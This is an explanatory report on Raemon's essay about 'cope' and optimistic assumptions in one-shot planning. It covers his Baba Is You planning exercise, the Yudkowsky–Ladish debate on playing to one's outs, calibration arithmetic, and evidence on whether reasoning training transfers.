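# Raemon on optimistic assumptions and "cope" in long-term planning

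## The post and the complaint behind it

*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* is a July 2024 essay by Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, about a mistake people make when they plan something they cannot rehearse. Raemon is a team member and moderator of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, and has been an organiser in its community since 2011. He cross-posted the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 July. He argues that people who can see only one way for a plan to succeed tend to judge the assumptions behind it likely just because the plan needs them. He saw this when he asked people to solve a puzzle level entirely in advance, and he suspects that people who plan for AI risk do the same. His evidence is a handful of informal sessions, which he describes in a few paragraphs.

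In this report, an optimistic assumption is a doubtful belief that a planner treats as likely because the plan fails without it. "Cope" is internet slang for a comforting rationalisation, and here it means the reasons people invent to make such an assumption look reasonable. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. One wrong prediction at 70% doesn't indicate bad calibration, but a long run of them does. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and several people in Raemon's sessions work on it.

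One-shot planning means writing a complete plan that must work the first time, with no experimenting beforehand. The "one shot" refers to the project as a whole. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the example of a shoe company, whose founders can make as many trial shoes as they like but get only one try at the company. A way of correcting mistakes later helps, but it can break too. In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates. A bad assumption may ruin a one-shot project entirely, rather than just one attempt, so it matters a good deal whether people can tell their bad assumptions from their good ones.

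### The game

Raemon took his puzzles from *Baba Is You*, a game by the Finnish developer Arvi Teikari that began as an entry in the 2017 Nordic Game Jam, according to Kotaku Australia. The player looks down on a small grid with a rabbit-like creature called Baba, some objects, and blocks with words on them. Words in a row make a rule. BABA IS YOU means that the player controls Baba, and ROCK IS PUSH means that Baba can push rocks. Baba can also push the words, so the player can change the rules. For example, the rule WALL IS STOP prevents anything from passing through walls, but a player who replaces STOP with PUSH can push the walls, according to Thinky Games' page on the game. Players can also turn themselves into a rock or change what counts as the goal, according to Nintendo's page.

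The whole level is visible from the start, so a player could in principle solve it without making a move. But the player may not know how an unfamiliar word behaves or what two rules do in combination. Players normally find out by experimenting, which Raemon's exercise doesn't allow.

A player can easily make an optimistic assumption. Suppose the flag that wins the level is behind a wall, and the words WALL IS STOP are in a corner where Baba cannot move them. Elsewhere in the level is a word the player has never seen. Nothing the player can think of gets Baba through the wall, so they assume the new word opens walls. They may be right, but their only reason for thinking so is that their other ideas have failed, and there may be options they haven't thought of.

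### "We might as well assume it's true"

Raemon opens the essay with a complaint he has heard repeatedly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has long argued that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone. The complaint is that people propose plans for dealing with AI that rest on a doubtful assumption. Some of these people say that if the assumption is false, everyone is doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it is true. Others find reasons why the assumption was never doubtful, which Raemon calls worse.

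That ranking seems right. Someone who says "we might as well assume it" still knows that this is a gamble and could estimate the odds if pressed, which someone who has come to find the assumption perfectly reasonable can no longer do. The plan may be an alignment scheme that, in Yudkowsky's view, avoids the hard part of the problem, or it may be something reckless that would probably make matters worse. Raemon notes that some people just think Yudkowsky is too pessimistic. They may be right, but even someone who thinks his odds are far too low can agree that needing something to be true is not evidence that it is.

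Yudkowsky made the case at greatest length in a post on 1 April 2022, which announced that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. Because of its date, the post could be read as an April Fools' joke. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, reports hearing Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days and considers the content mostly serious.

In the post, Yudkowsky starts from the view that humanity's chance of survival is close to zero, and he proposes aiming for "dignity" instead of success. He measures dignity in log odds. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the base-2 logarithm of the odds goes up by about one whenever a small p doubles. Moving from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore earns about one "bit" of dignity, as does moving from 1% to 2%. The unit is meant to motivate people by letting them count their progress without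 having to believe that it will be enough.

Most of the post consists of questions from an imagined reader, and the second is relevant here. The reader has a clever scheme and wants to act as if it will work, since everyone dies regardless if the arguments against it are correct. Yudkowsky refuses, saying that a person who reasons from a false fact has stopped living in the real world. The reader then appeals to expected utility, the rule of weighing each outcome by its probability, and argues that we should plan for the worlds where the scheme is feasible because all the value lies there.

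This is a better argument than it may sound. Call the assumption A and its probability p. A plan's chance of success is then

p × (chance if A is true) + (1 − p) × (chance if A is false).

If A being false means doom no matter what anyone does, the second term is zero for every plan, so the best plan overall is the best plan given A. This holds even if p stays at 5%, so the argument can justify acting on A but not believing it. It justifies acting on A only if every plan really would fail when A is false.

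Yudkowsky's main answer amounts to denying that last condition. He thinks that in the worlds where humanity survives, people mostly kept an accurate picture of an awful situation and improved their chances where they could, until something went unexpectedly well and they were in a position to use it. Good surprises happen, but it is much less likely that the surprise will be the one somebody's plan required.

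To illustrate the effect on the calculation with invented numbers, suppose A has a 5% probability, and the scheme succeeds half the time if A is true and never if it is false. Suppose steadier work has a 3% chance either way. If the planner assumes A, the scheme looks far better, at 50% against 3%. Across all the worlds, the scheme has a 2.5% chance and the steadier work has 3%, nearly all of which comes from worlds the planner had dismissed. But if the steadier work has only a 1% chance, the scheme is better. The comparison therefore depends on the chance of success in worlds where A is false. Yudkowsky describes those worlds but doesn't estimate that chance.

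His point about how people use the argument in practice does not depend on that estimate. They don't make one such assumption and stop. They run into another unpleasant fact, say again that they may as well suppose it false, and carry on like this without keeping count. With three assumptions at 20% each, the first writes off 80% of the probability, the second a further 16% and the third 3.2%. What remains is

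0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8%. At each step the planner felt that they were taking a one-in-five chance, and the finished plan has less than one chance in a hundred of even applying to the real world. Yudkowsky's rule is that if the expected-utility argument were ever good, a person could use it exactly once.

Multiplying the probabilities treats the assumptions as independent. If they tend to be true together, their combined probability is higher, up to 20% if they are either all true or all false. Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a related problem, in which almost any event can be made to look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a modest probability. Still, a planner can't check for either problem without writing the assumptions down.

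He adds that the individual probabilities are themselves too high. He thinks alignment resembles rocket prototyping or computer security, where things go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. A scheme that seems to him certain to work might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has, he says, about none. He bases this steep discount on the comparison with those fields, not on any record of how such estimates have turned out, so a reader who thinks alignment is a more forgiving problem has little reason to accept the exact figures.

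Yudkowsky thinks that desperate schemes usually make things worse, partly because of who invents them. A person who answers one objection with "otherwise we're all doomed" will answer the next the same way, even if it is that the scheme is dangerous. Such schemes also take resources from people working on the situation as it appears to be. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he argues for an international ban on superintelligence and against individual acts of violence, Yudkowsky makes the underlying point that high stakes don't affect whether a plan will work. He uses the crude example that killing puppies does not cure cancer, however certain a parent is that their child has it.

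### Playing to your outs

Ladish published his reply the same month. He grants, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He says his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's, but he dislikes the frame. When he searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, which he did not find inspiring. He prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering* that Eli Rose had suggested to him in conversation. It means that a player who is badly behind should stop trying to limit the losses, work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs"), and play in a way that wins if one of them is drawn.

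This looks like advice to bet on something unlikely because everything else loses, which is what Yudkowsky was complaining about. Ladish admits that the frame carries this risk. He distinguishes betting on a "comfortable improbability" from working on something that has to go right if anyone is to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others seem unlikely to come together in time. He also thinks a person who knows of no outs should look for some rather than settle for the nearest thing to one.

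To see the difference, suppose survival requires three separate things, each with a 20% chance, which again makes the total 0.8%. A researcher who raises one of them to 40% doubles the total to 1.6% and earns about one bit of dignity. This researcher can believe all the real numbers, including the discouraging ones for the two things other people are working on, while the person Yudkowsky has in mind has the same 0.8% but has lost track of it.

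The distinction is hard to apply because knowing that something lies on the path of every successful plan requires knowing roughly what the successful plans are. Joe Collman made this point in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Ladish's post, where he argued that we don't know our outs in reality as we do in *Magic*. What looks like an out may not be one, and the outs a person has thought of may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who plays to the outs they can think of may be wrecking others without noticing. Collman also observed that people make this mistake without realizing it, because they never ask whether someone else has found an approach they missed.

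Ladish accepted that finding outs is very hard, and said that he did not currently know of any. He was working on things that outs might require. But he thought it a bigger problem that people weren't trying to come up with good plans at all, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Collman largely agreed about motivation, but worried that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. A frame that helps most of its readers can therefore still do net harm if a few of them conclude from it that something drastic is necessary.

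Another commenter noted that even a correctly identified out may not be worth playing. In a card game, any win is better than any loss, so the player takes the best out available, however unlikely it is to work. Outside the game, a drastic step might justify a great deal of pain if it improves the chance of survival by 2%, but might not if it improves it by only 0.02%. Someone who asks only which out is best will not notice whether it helps enough to be worth the pain.

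## The puzzle exercise and the error it showed

People who think they have found the only way out of a bad situation can rarely check whether they were right, but in a puzzle game they can find out within minutes.

### How the exercise works

Raemon published instructions for the exercise in a separate post, *Exercise*, after testing it on about six people, including himself. It takes two to three hours. The player picks a level they haven't played before, preferably with at least one new element, and studies it without making a move. They write down whatever seems relevant, along with their thoughts as they occur. They also guess how each unfamiliar element might behave, and Raemon recommends two or three guesses for each.

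Next, the player writes a complete plan as a list of steps. The plan can branch where they aren't sure what a step will do, but Raemon suggests only one or two backups, because covering every possibility would take too long. A player who gets stuck sets a timer for ten minutes and tries to think of ten strategies that might help, which can include having a snack.

The player then gives each step a probability of going as expected and considers what might happen instead. If another outcome looks more likely than the one they planned for, they revise the plan. Finally, they write down the chance that the whole plan will work, which should be well below the chance for a typical step. If a plan has five steps and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the whole plan has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance.

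The player carries out the plan only after this. If it fails, they spend another ten minutes thinking of strategies and write a new one. After three earnest attempts, they can solve the level however they like. They always finish with a ten-minute review of how they could have reached the key idea sooner and whether their approach would help with other problems.

Raemon also asks players whether they had any "surprise surprises", where they were wrong about something they hadn't expected to be wrong about. In one version of the exercise, each move uses up an imaginary $5,000 and a week of research time, which discourages fiddling.

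### Nine forecasts, nine failures

The main results in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* come from three junior alignment researchers, who each did the exercise alone with Raemon. Two were new to the game, and the third had played a bit of it and started near where he had left off. Each looked at a level for a while, said that it seemed impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. It was false, and the plan failed. Each then chose a different assumption, again admitting that they wouldn't normally have believed it, and gave that one 70% too. The second and third plans also failed. One of the three lowered his estimate to 60% at some point because he had been wrong the last time.

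If the three were well calibrated and their forecasts were independent, the chance of nine failures in a row would be 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000 (about 1 in 38,000 counting the one forecast at 60%). But the forecasts probably weren't independent. Someone who has misunderstood how a level works may get all three attempts wrong for the same reason. If each person's forecasts were either all right or all wrong, there were only three independent events, and the chance of all three failing is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The two newcomers may even have got stuck on the same level, in which case they could have made the same mistake.

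So 70% was very probably too high, but it is hard to tell by how much. At the usual 5% significance level, nine independent failures would rule out a true success rate above about 28%, while three would rule out only rates above 63%.

It is stranger that the participants barely changed their estimates after failing. Suppose that a player starts out unsure about their own judgement, and thinks it equally likely that their 70% guesses come true 70% of the time or only 10% of the time. Two failures in a row have a 9% chance in the first case and an 81% chance in the second. The player should now think the second case nine times as likely, and the next guess that feels like 70% should get

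0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10% = 16%.

The exact figure depends on the invented starting point, but almost any starting point that allows for some self-doubt leads to a large drop. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* describes a similar habit called the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks ran late. One explanation is that they concentrate on the details of the new task and ignore their record. Raemon's participants also mostly ignored their record, even though it was only minutes old.

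A reader later asked Raemon whether the participants had played any levels normally first. He recalled that the newcomers had solved the first couple of levels by planning in advance, before reaching the one they failed. He had forgotten this when he wrote the essay. He conceded that it weakened the rhetorical force of the result, though those levels mostly teach the rules and are much easier. Calibration is measured over all of a person's forecasts, so leaving out the correct ones makes the record look worse than it was. If each newcomer solved two levels this way and said 70% both times, the three researchers were right 4 times out of 13, or 31%. That is higher than zero but still far below 70%.

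Raemon's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got similar results. He gives no count, only the example of someone who was 90% sure of a plan that failed.

He ran the exercise again with a mix of younger and more experienced people from AI safety, several of whom leaned pessimistic, and he thinks this group did better overall. One person made a correct plan on the first try. Another person's plan failed, but they had given it a suitably low chance of working. A third, whom Raemon calls Bob, gave each of his three attempts about a 50% chance, and all three failed. A well-calibrated person would fail all three 12.5% of the time, so this is weak evidence that Bob was overconfident. It is also unclear whether pessimism made anyone a better judge of plans. On levels where most plans fail, a person who gives every plan a low chance will look well calibrated even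 if they can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

Bob's reaction is more informative than Bob's score. Bob had expected the task to be hard but doable, with some surprises, but the errors turned up in places Bob hadn't thought to look. Bob came away doubting long-term planning altogether, and alarmed at how many people talk confidently as if they can see several steps ahead. Bob's problem was different from the three researchers' problem. An estimate of 50% may have been about right for Bob's plans, but it didn't help Bob find what was wrong with them.

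### Readers who tried it

Readers who tried the exercise had mixed results, and some did very well. Several played "Tiny Pond" and "The River", two levels that Raemon recommends for people with some experience. kaleb, a mathematician who had played the game about five years earlier, tried Tiny Pond alone before leading a meetup on the exercise and found it a bit too easy. Because kaleb remembered how everything in the level worked and was very sure of each step, there was nothing to be surprised about. At the meetup, one attendee was still very stuck on the same level after two rounds of planning and listing strategies. After half an hour of ordinary play, this person tried The River with a partner, and they reached the correct solution after one round.

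Many people at the meetup thought the exercise was artificial, because a researcher would always play around with a problem before committing to a plan. kaleb suggested letting players choose two or three small experiments, run them, and then go back to planning. That would be closer to how research works, but it would remove some of the surprises that players are supposed to anticipate.

One reader solved both levels with the first plan they carried out, after scrapping many others that lacked important parts or had too low a chance of success. When a plan depended on some rule working in an unlikely way, this reader wrote down about 10%, and looked for alternatives after seeing the number. The three researchers wrote down 70% at a similar point and went ahead.

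Another reader, who had played only the first part of the game, aimed to be about 90% confident before making a move. On two levels they recognised that their first idea would fail and kept going until they found a correct solution, which took 40 to 45 minutes per level. A third level was easy enough that they found five candidate solutions, which they rated 65% to 90% likely to work. All five worked. Five successes at an average of about 78% would happen more than a quarter of the time, so this isn't evidence of underconfidence.

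These successes shouldn't be compared directly with the nine failures, because the test conditions were different. Most of these readers knew the game, they could choose whether to post their results, and several played levels that Raemon had picked because they seemed fair.

A participant in one of Raemon's workshops had an experience closer to the original one. In *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, a research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, recalls being convinced that one solution was the only clear one. It was wrong, and they saw the right one as soon as they gave it up. After playing three levels, they realised that in each they had been too quick to reject options that conflicted with how they were sure the world worked.

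### "There must be a solution"

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the three researchers' reasoning was better than it looks. Call the doubtful assumption X. The reasoning is:

1. There is a solution.
2. If X is false, there is no solution.
3. Therefore X is true.

The argument is valid. In a puzzle game the first premise is also true, because the designer made sure of it. A player who really had ruled out everything else would be right to believe X, however odd it seemed. The researchers were wrong about the second premise, because they had searched much less thoroughly than they thought. Raemon agreed with this analysis.

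To put numbers on it, take the player who hopes that an unfamiliar word opens walls. Ignoring for a moment that every level has a solution, suppose the player thinks there are three possibilities, only one of which can be true:

- The word opens walls, and that is how to win (5%).
- There is some other route the player hasn't seen (45%).
- The level can't be solved (50%).

Now the player remembers that the level can be solved, which eliminates the last possibility. The first two add up to 50%, so the probability that the word opens walls becomes

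0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 10%.

The guarantee has doubled it, but has also doubled the probability of an unseen route, to 90%. To reach 70%, the player would have had to give unseen routes only about 2% at the start, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02) is about 70%. Very few people stuck on a puzzle have searched it that well. When the first such guess fails, the player has learned that their picture of the level was wrong somewhere, so unseen routes should look more likely on the second attempt.

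This fits one experienced player's estimate that when they have convinced themselves a level is impossible and start trying unlikely things just in case, something works less than 10% of the time. On what they call the "final" level of the game, they spent hours on a plan that was complete except for one obstacle in the middle. They eventually won with a completely different approach, without ever solving that obstacle.

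In a real problem, the first premise may be false too. Without the guarantee, the probability in the example stays at 5%. Even a player who was right to give unseen routes only 2% would get no further than

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.50) = 9%.

A person who reasons this way about a real problem can therefore both overrate their search and assume without good reason that a solution exists. Raemon saw the researchers make only the first mistake. They knew that their level had a solution, so the exercise doesn't show whether people also make the second.

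### What a better test would need

The sample is tiny, and Raemon had no control group. He doesn't know whether the three researchers had ever practised calibration, and perhaps they would have said 70% about anything they were unsure of. The exercise could produce the data to check this, since players give a probability for every step, but Raemon reports only on the doubtful assumptions. If ordinary steps rated at 70% work out about 70% of the time, and the doubtful assumptions almost never do, then people misjudge those assumptions in particular.

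Raemon's best evidence is that participants said several times that the level was impossible without the assumption, and that they wouldn't normally think the assumption very likely, and then gave it a 70% probability. Someone who was merely overconfident would have no reason to say those things before giving the estimate. However, Raemon wrote this up several months later, and he admits to some confirmation bias because his first thought was that it looked like what Yudkowsky had been complaining about.

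His choice of levels probably made failure more likely. At first he had newcomers start at the beginning of the game, while people who had played before resumed near where they had stopped. But people tend to stop at a level that is too hard for them. At one of his workshops, somebody spent two hours on such a level, looked up the solution and decided they could never have found it. The third researcher's level may have been another example. *Baba Is You* also has many levels where the obvious approaches don't work. Raemon has since built a new opening level and picked out the two that readers tried. He accepts that puzzles are more counterintuitive than most of reality, but he thinks they are mostly easier and clearer than real scientific problems.

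One commenter suggested using the game's level editor to make a set of levels, some of them impossible, and asking players to write either a solution or a proof that none exists. The commenter expected people to do even worse on this test. It would be even more useful if some players knew that their levels could be solved and others, with the same levels, did not. In the example above, a careful player would estimate 10% with the guarantee and 5% without it. Players who rate an assumption as likely just because their plan needs it would give about the same estimate in both groups, since their plan needs it either way.

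Psychologists and economists have looked for wishful thinking under better conditions. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five pattern-identification experiments with 1,714 participants. Participants were less likely to correctly identify patterns that could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money, and this effect was stronger when the patterns were more ambiguous. Larger rewards for accuracy reduced the effect only when participants could make the pattern clearer with more effort.

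These participants had no argument like "there must be a solution" to rely on. A pattern doesn't become less likely because it comes with a shock, so their mistake is easier to attribute to wishful thinking than the one Raemon saw. But the effect disappeared when participants stood to gain money instead of losing it, which led Engelmann and colleagues to conclude that negative emotions are an important cause. A player who hopes to solve a puzzle is more like the participants who could gain money, unless the player dreads another failure in front of Raemon.

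Other researchers doubt that wanting something makes people think it more likely. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* describes tests that gave people all the information they needed to estimate a probability, so differences in prior knowledge couldn't explain the result. Its subtitle calls the search for a genuinely motivational bias "unsuccessful". Raemon's result doesn't depend on who is right, because a player who wrongly believes they have checked every other route can get to 70% without wishful thinking.

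## Training people to notice the error

In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Raemon describes a second mistake, which can make a player waste an hour on a puzzle even if they believe nothing doubtful. He found it mainly in his own practice. He would work wherever he felt traction, a sense of making progress, and realise much later that the work had been no use.

### Traction in the wrong direction

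This happened to Raemon in three ways. In *Baba Is You*, some parts of a level are easy to push around, so a player starts with those. This is forward chaining, or working from the available moves towards the goal. It often gives the player more options, but not the ones they need to win. Raemon thinks it is often faster to backchain, or start from the goal and work out what must come just before it.

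In strategy games, Raemon would make choices that earned him 10 extra units of production, then reach the next stage and find that he needed 100. As an invented example, suppose a player produces 10 units a round and will need to produce 110 in six rounds' time. Adding 10 units to production every round gets them to 70. Investments that raise it by half every round get them to 10 × 1.5⁶, or about 114. But the second strategy is behind for the first three rounds, so a player who goes by visible progress will choose the first. Raemon thinks he should have asked whether the game would ever get suddenly harder, and whether tinkering would prepare him for that.

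The third case was a problem from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that require little formal maths. Raemon tried several approaches, looked for considerations he had missed, and made models and estimates. This felt productive, but he got the wrong answer. His study partner, who relied more on thought experiments, got the right one. The case shows that a person can feel they are reasoning well when they aren't, though one problem isn't enough to show that thought experiments work better.

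A commenter thought that Raemon's praise of backchaining contradicted his own exercise, in which people had apparently tried to backchain and done badly. The commenter thought they would have done better by playing around with possibilities, which is closer to forward chaining. Raemon replied that he thought the participants had mostly been forward chaining in their heads, simulating moves from the starting position until they got stuck, and only then coming up with their doubtful assumptions. He said he had done the same when he first tried the exercise.

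That may be how they got stuck, but backchaining can lead to the same error. A player who works back from the flag will soon write down "something has to open this wall". This requirement of the plan becomes an optimistic assumption once the player takes it as a prediction that something will. Backchaining helps people avoid irrelevant work, but they can still end up believing whatever their plan requires.

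The faster direction also depends on the problem. *Why people predict backward or forward* gives the example of a maze with many dead ends and only one route to the exit, where tracing back from the exit avoids the dead ends that someone starting at the entrance would run into. Raemon thinks forward chaining can sometimes be fine for a startup, but that only a fairly narrow set of outcomes would count as success against existential risk.

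### What to listen for

The participants in Raemon's sessions said that their level was impossible unless some assumption was true. Trainees can learn to listen for this claim, which is useful because people make it before they give their estimate. The claim may be correct, but trainees should still ask how likely the assumption seemed before the plan depended on it, and how hard they have looked for another way.

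People don't always notice what they are saying to themselves, and Raemon usually won't be there to hear it. This is one reason to write down thoughts as they occur during the exercise, as Raemon recommends. The Timaeus research lead who wrote *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* after attending his October 2024 workshop considers such a log a shortcut for people who haven't trained themselves to notice their own thinking.

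Trainees also learn to tell a crisp solution from a vague one. In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024), Raemon recalls that in his early physics practice, he would look up the answer once he felt pretty sure and couldn't think of anything else to check, and he was wrong more often than right. Eventually he had a model of a problem so clear that any other answer would have really surprised him. After that he still made mistakes, mostly from impatience, but he could tell when parts of his reasoning were vague. He says that true solutions in *Baba Is You* often feel inevitable in the same way.

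The question "would I be surprised if another answer were right?" is better than "am I sure?", because it makes a person think about the other answers. But a model that feels crisp can still be wrong, and Raemon gives no figures for how often his were. He recommends writing down a probability, or a sentence such as "this seems probably right but I have some doubts", before looking at the answer. Someone who does this for a few dozen problems can check whether they are right more often when their model feels crisp.

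### Habits for making plans

Raemon tries to have at least three hypotheses before spending a lot of time on something. A plan counts as one, since it is the hypothesis that doing X is the best way to achieve Y. With only one idea, a person easily gets tunnel vision and doesn't notice that it is doomed. With two, they may see all evidence as favouring one or the other. Raemon finds that having three naturally leads to thinking of more. The person has to actually believe in each hypothesis, so adding two weak alternatives to a favourite doesn't count.

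This habit would have helped the three researchers, who considered one explanation at a time and replaced it only after it failed. The research lead wasn't fully convinced by the habit, but liked the related trick of trying to prove that one's favourite idea is impossible. Looking for alternatives also takes time, and a commenter on one of Raemon's earlier posts argued that a long search for something much better will usually fail because most ordinary problems already have well-optimised, boring solutions. Raemon replied that he meant ambitious goals that have no established method.

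To backchain a real project, Raemon suggests describing at least one concrete world in which it has succeeded, and preferably two more to avoid getting attached to the first. The planner then imagines the steps shortly before the end and works backward until at least one complete path connects the goal to their current resources. They don't need to map every branch. While working, they can make a tally mark whenever they seem to have strayed from the goal, and ask whether what they are doing helps achieve it.

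Some controlled evidence supports this habit. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reports four experiments in which participants planned a task backward, forward or in no specified direction, and then predicted when they would finish. Those who planned backward predicted later completion times, which is a shift in the right direction because people tend to underestimate how long tasks take (the planning fallacy). But the experiments were about how long a plan would take, whereas Raemon's participants were wrong about whether their plans would work at all.

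The essay ends with advice that Raemon calls his best guess. He is more hopeful about researchers who:

- have worked on a few different types of problem, and learned where their intuitions stop being useful;
- list their foundational assumptions, ask what they would do if these were false, and grieve for any that turn out to be illusions;
- talk to mentors with different viewpoints and try to combine what they learn;
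- have thought through everything that must go right for their research to pay off.

He is also hopeful about people who think all this is not enough and look for more ways to improve their chances. The two lists protect most directly against optimistic assumptions, and mentors may know of routes that the researcher has missed.

### From an assumption to a prediction

Raemon thinks most people never put their research plans into a form they could bet on. *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* (2024) gives prompts for doing so, such as what you would physically observe if the plan failed or mattered less than you thought, what you would see if plan B were much better, and what the ideal experiment would be, even if it were absurdly expensive.

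Take an invented example. A researcher plans to spend a year improving a tool that detects lies by reading an AI model's internal activity. The plan assumes that "the method should carry over to larger models". As it stands, nobody could lose a bet on that, because it doesn't say which models, how well or by when. If the plan failed, the researcher would see the tool miss lies in a larger model, or flag honest answers as lies. The cheapest version of that experiment uses the next model up. So the researcher writes:

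"There is a 70% chance that by 31 March, the tool, trained only on the small model, will catch at least 80% of the lies in a fixed test set from the next larger model and flag at most 5% of the honest answers."

Suppose that the test takes two weeks, and that if it fails, the other 50 weeks of the plan would be wasted. If p is the chance of failure, running the test first saves on average

50p − 2 weeks.

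At a 30% chance of failure, it saves 13 weeks. It is worth running whenever the chance of failure is above 4%, so the researcher should run it even if the estimated 70% chance of success is far off. This fits Raemon's remark that most of the immediate value comes from turning the assumption into a question rather than from putting a number on it. People often realise that they don't expect the plan to work as soon as they see the question.

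The prediction is narrower than the assumption, though. A tool that works on the next model up may still fail on a much larger one, so the researcher needs to write down, as a separate assumption, that it will work there too.

### Feedbackloop-first rationality

These habits come from a training programme Raemon proposed in August 2023 in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*. A feedback loop is the cycle of acting, seeing the result and correcting. Raemon's central claim is that hard problems are hard because their feedback loops are bad, and that people can learn to think better about them by inventing better loops. He cares more about the loop than about the answer to any one exercise.

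The programme has five parts. Trainees practise difficult problems with clear answers, and after each one they review how they could have thought better. They then look for exercises closer to their real goals, and for ways to get better feedback in their actual work. Finally, they try things that seem helpful even if they can't explain why.

Raemon started with the puzzles in *Thinking Physics*, aiming to be 95% confident before he checked an answer. He graded himself partly on being right, but mainly on whether he had learned something about how to think. Over a longer period he checked whether he was getting better at the puzzles, and over a still longer one, whether he was getting better at his job at LessWrong. The last check matters most, but the first two give quicker and clearer feedback.

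One reader objected that feedback loops suit engineering, where people know their goal, and could harm a young science. Darwin boarded the *Beagle* believing species were permanent, and it is hard to see what exercise would have given him the idea that they change. The reader worried that people who want quick feedback will settle on a precise question before they understand what to ask. Raemon replied that this was already happening, since researchers drift towards whatever gives clear results. He wanted to offer them a better option than either doing that or spending years on curious exploration with no way to tell if it was working.

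### Whether the training transfers

Getting better at puzzles is of little use unless it helps with other things. Raemon wrote in *Exercise* that he didn't know whether the *Baba Is You* exercise would transfer to the areas he cares about. In the July 2024 essay, he said the programme hadn't yet produced a result he could point to as clearly helpful.

Raemon got good at a calibration game from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy within a couple of hours, but the skill didn't transfer very well when he began predicting things that mattered to him. Decades of casually predicting events in his own life hadn't made him calibrated either. Part of the difficulty was that useful predictions take a lot of work to write. He had been interested in calibration for real life since 2020, but reported in April 2024 that he had become good enough for it to matter only three weeks earlier.

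The practice also takes a lot of time. In *Raemon's Deliberate ("Purposeful?") Practice Club*, a log from late 2023, he describes practicing the reflex game *Downwell* for a month. He watched recordings of himself in slow motion and noted the cause of every injury, but barely improved. According to *Rationality Research Report* (2024), he eventually needed 30 to 50 hours to get noticeably better at a video game, and 40 hours for *Thinking Physics*. Another member of the practice club had beaten the puzzle game *Snakebird* without hints, and found that the techniques only partly carried over to *Baba Is You*. If skills transfer only partly between two puzzle games, they probably won't transfer easily to research.

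Nine people attended Raemon's April 2024 workshop, and two dropped out. He thinks nobody made a major change to a long-term plan. Participants rated the workshop 5.5 out of 7 on average, where 4 meant "about the same" as whatever else they could have been doing. They would have paid about $800. But these ratings mostly measure whether the workshop felt useful, and Raemon's physics problem had felt useful too.

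After the October workshop, the research lead guessed that the techniques had already saved days of work. A commenter asked how anyone knew that the skills transferred. Raemon answered that he now almost never felt stuck on impossible-looking problems, but admitted this was weak evidence because it is easy to be deluded about one's approach. He had also recorded a prediction six months earlier, giving only a 10% chance that in the week before it came due he would have suggested to a colleague that they make several plans and choose the best. He had done so several times. This shows that he kept the habit, but not that his colleagues' plans improved.

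Raemon also commissioned a literature review, *Transfer Learning in Humans* (2024), which took about 20 hours. Its most relevant result comes from a meta-analysis by Keith and Frese, covering 2,183 people who were learning software tools or programming languages. Trainees who were encouraged to make errors and reflect on them did better than those encouraged to avoid errors, by 0.44 standard deviations overall and by 0.8 on tasks where they had to adapt what they had learned. The advantage appeared only where trainees could clearly see that they had made an error. Raemon's puzzles meet that condition, but moving from one software task to another is a much smaller step than moving from puzzles to research plans.

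Longer courses had some general effect. In a trial with 895 Venezuelan students, a year-long course in decision-making, held four days a week, produced gains of 0.35, 0.43 and 0.11 on three ability tests. In a separate experiment with 347 people, those who worked through examples of the law of large numbers did roughly 0.55 better at applying it to new problems than those who only read a description. A weekend workshop is much shorter than the year-long course, but the second result suggests that a specific idea can transfer with less work.

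On calibration, the review found no study of whether forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. It quotes Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting*, which says judgement calibrated in one context "transfers poorly, if at all, to another". Their example is bridge players, whose good calibration about tricks doesn't make them good political forecasters. The reviewer tried to trace the research behind this claim and was referred only to the bridge finding. *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, a review of a century of transfer research, finds substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but says critical conditions for many key questions are untested.

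Raemon has conceded that the lack of evidence for general transfer is one of the better objections to his programme. He compares the skills he teaches to arithmetic, which doesn't make people better at everything but is useful where it applies, as long as they also learn to notice when it does. This claim is more modest than general transfer, and more plausible. To benefit, a researcher would only have to recognise the thought "if this isn't true, it's impossible" when it comes up at work.

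In February 2025 Raemon reported that he now aims to make people fluent enough to use a skill in their day job, where the benefits justify the time spent practicing. Techniques that take an hour to do properly need five-minute or even 30-second versions, because people won't use the long ones most of the time. He also recommends going through a written list of prompts every morning, even on days when it seems unnecessary, so that the habit is there when it matters.

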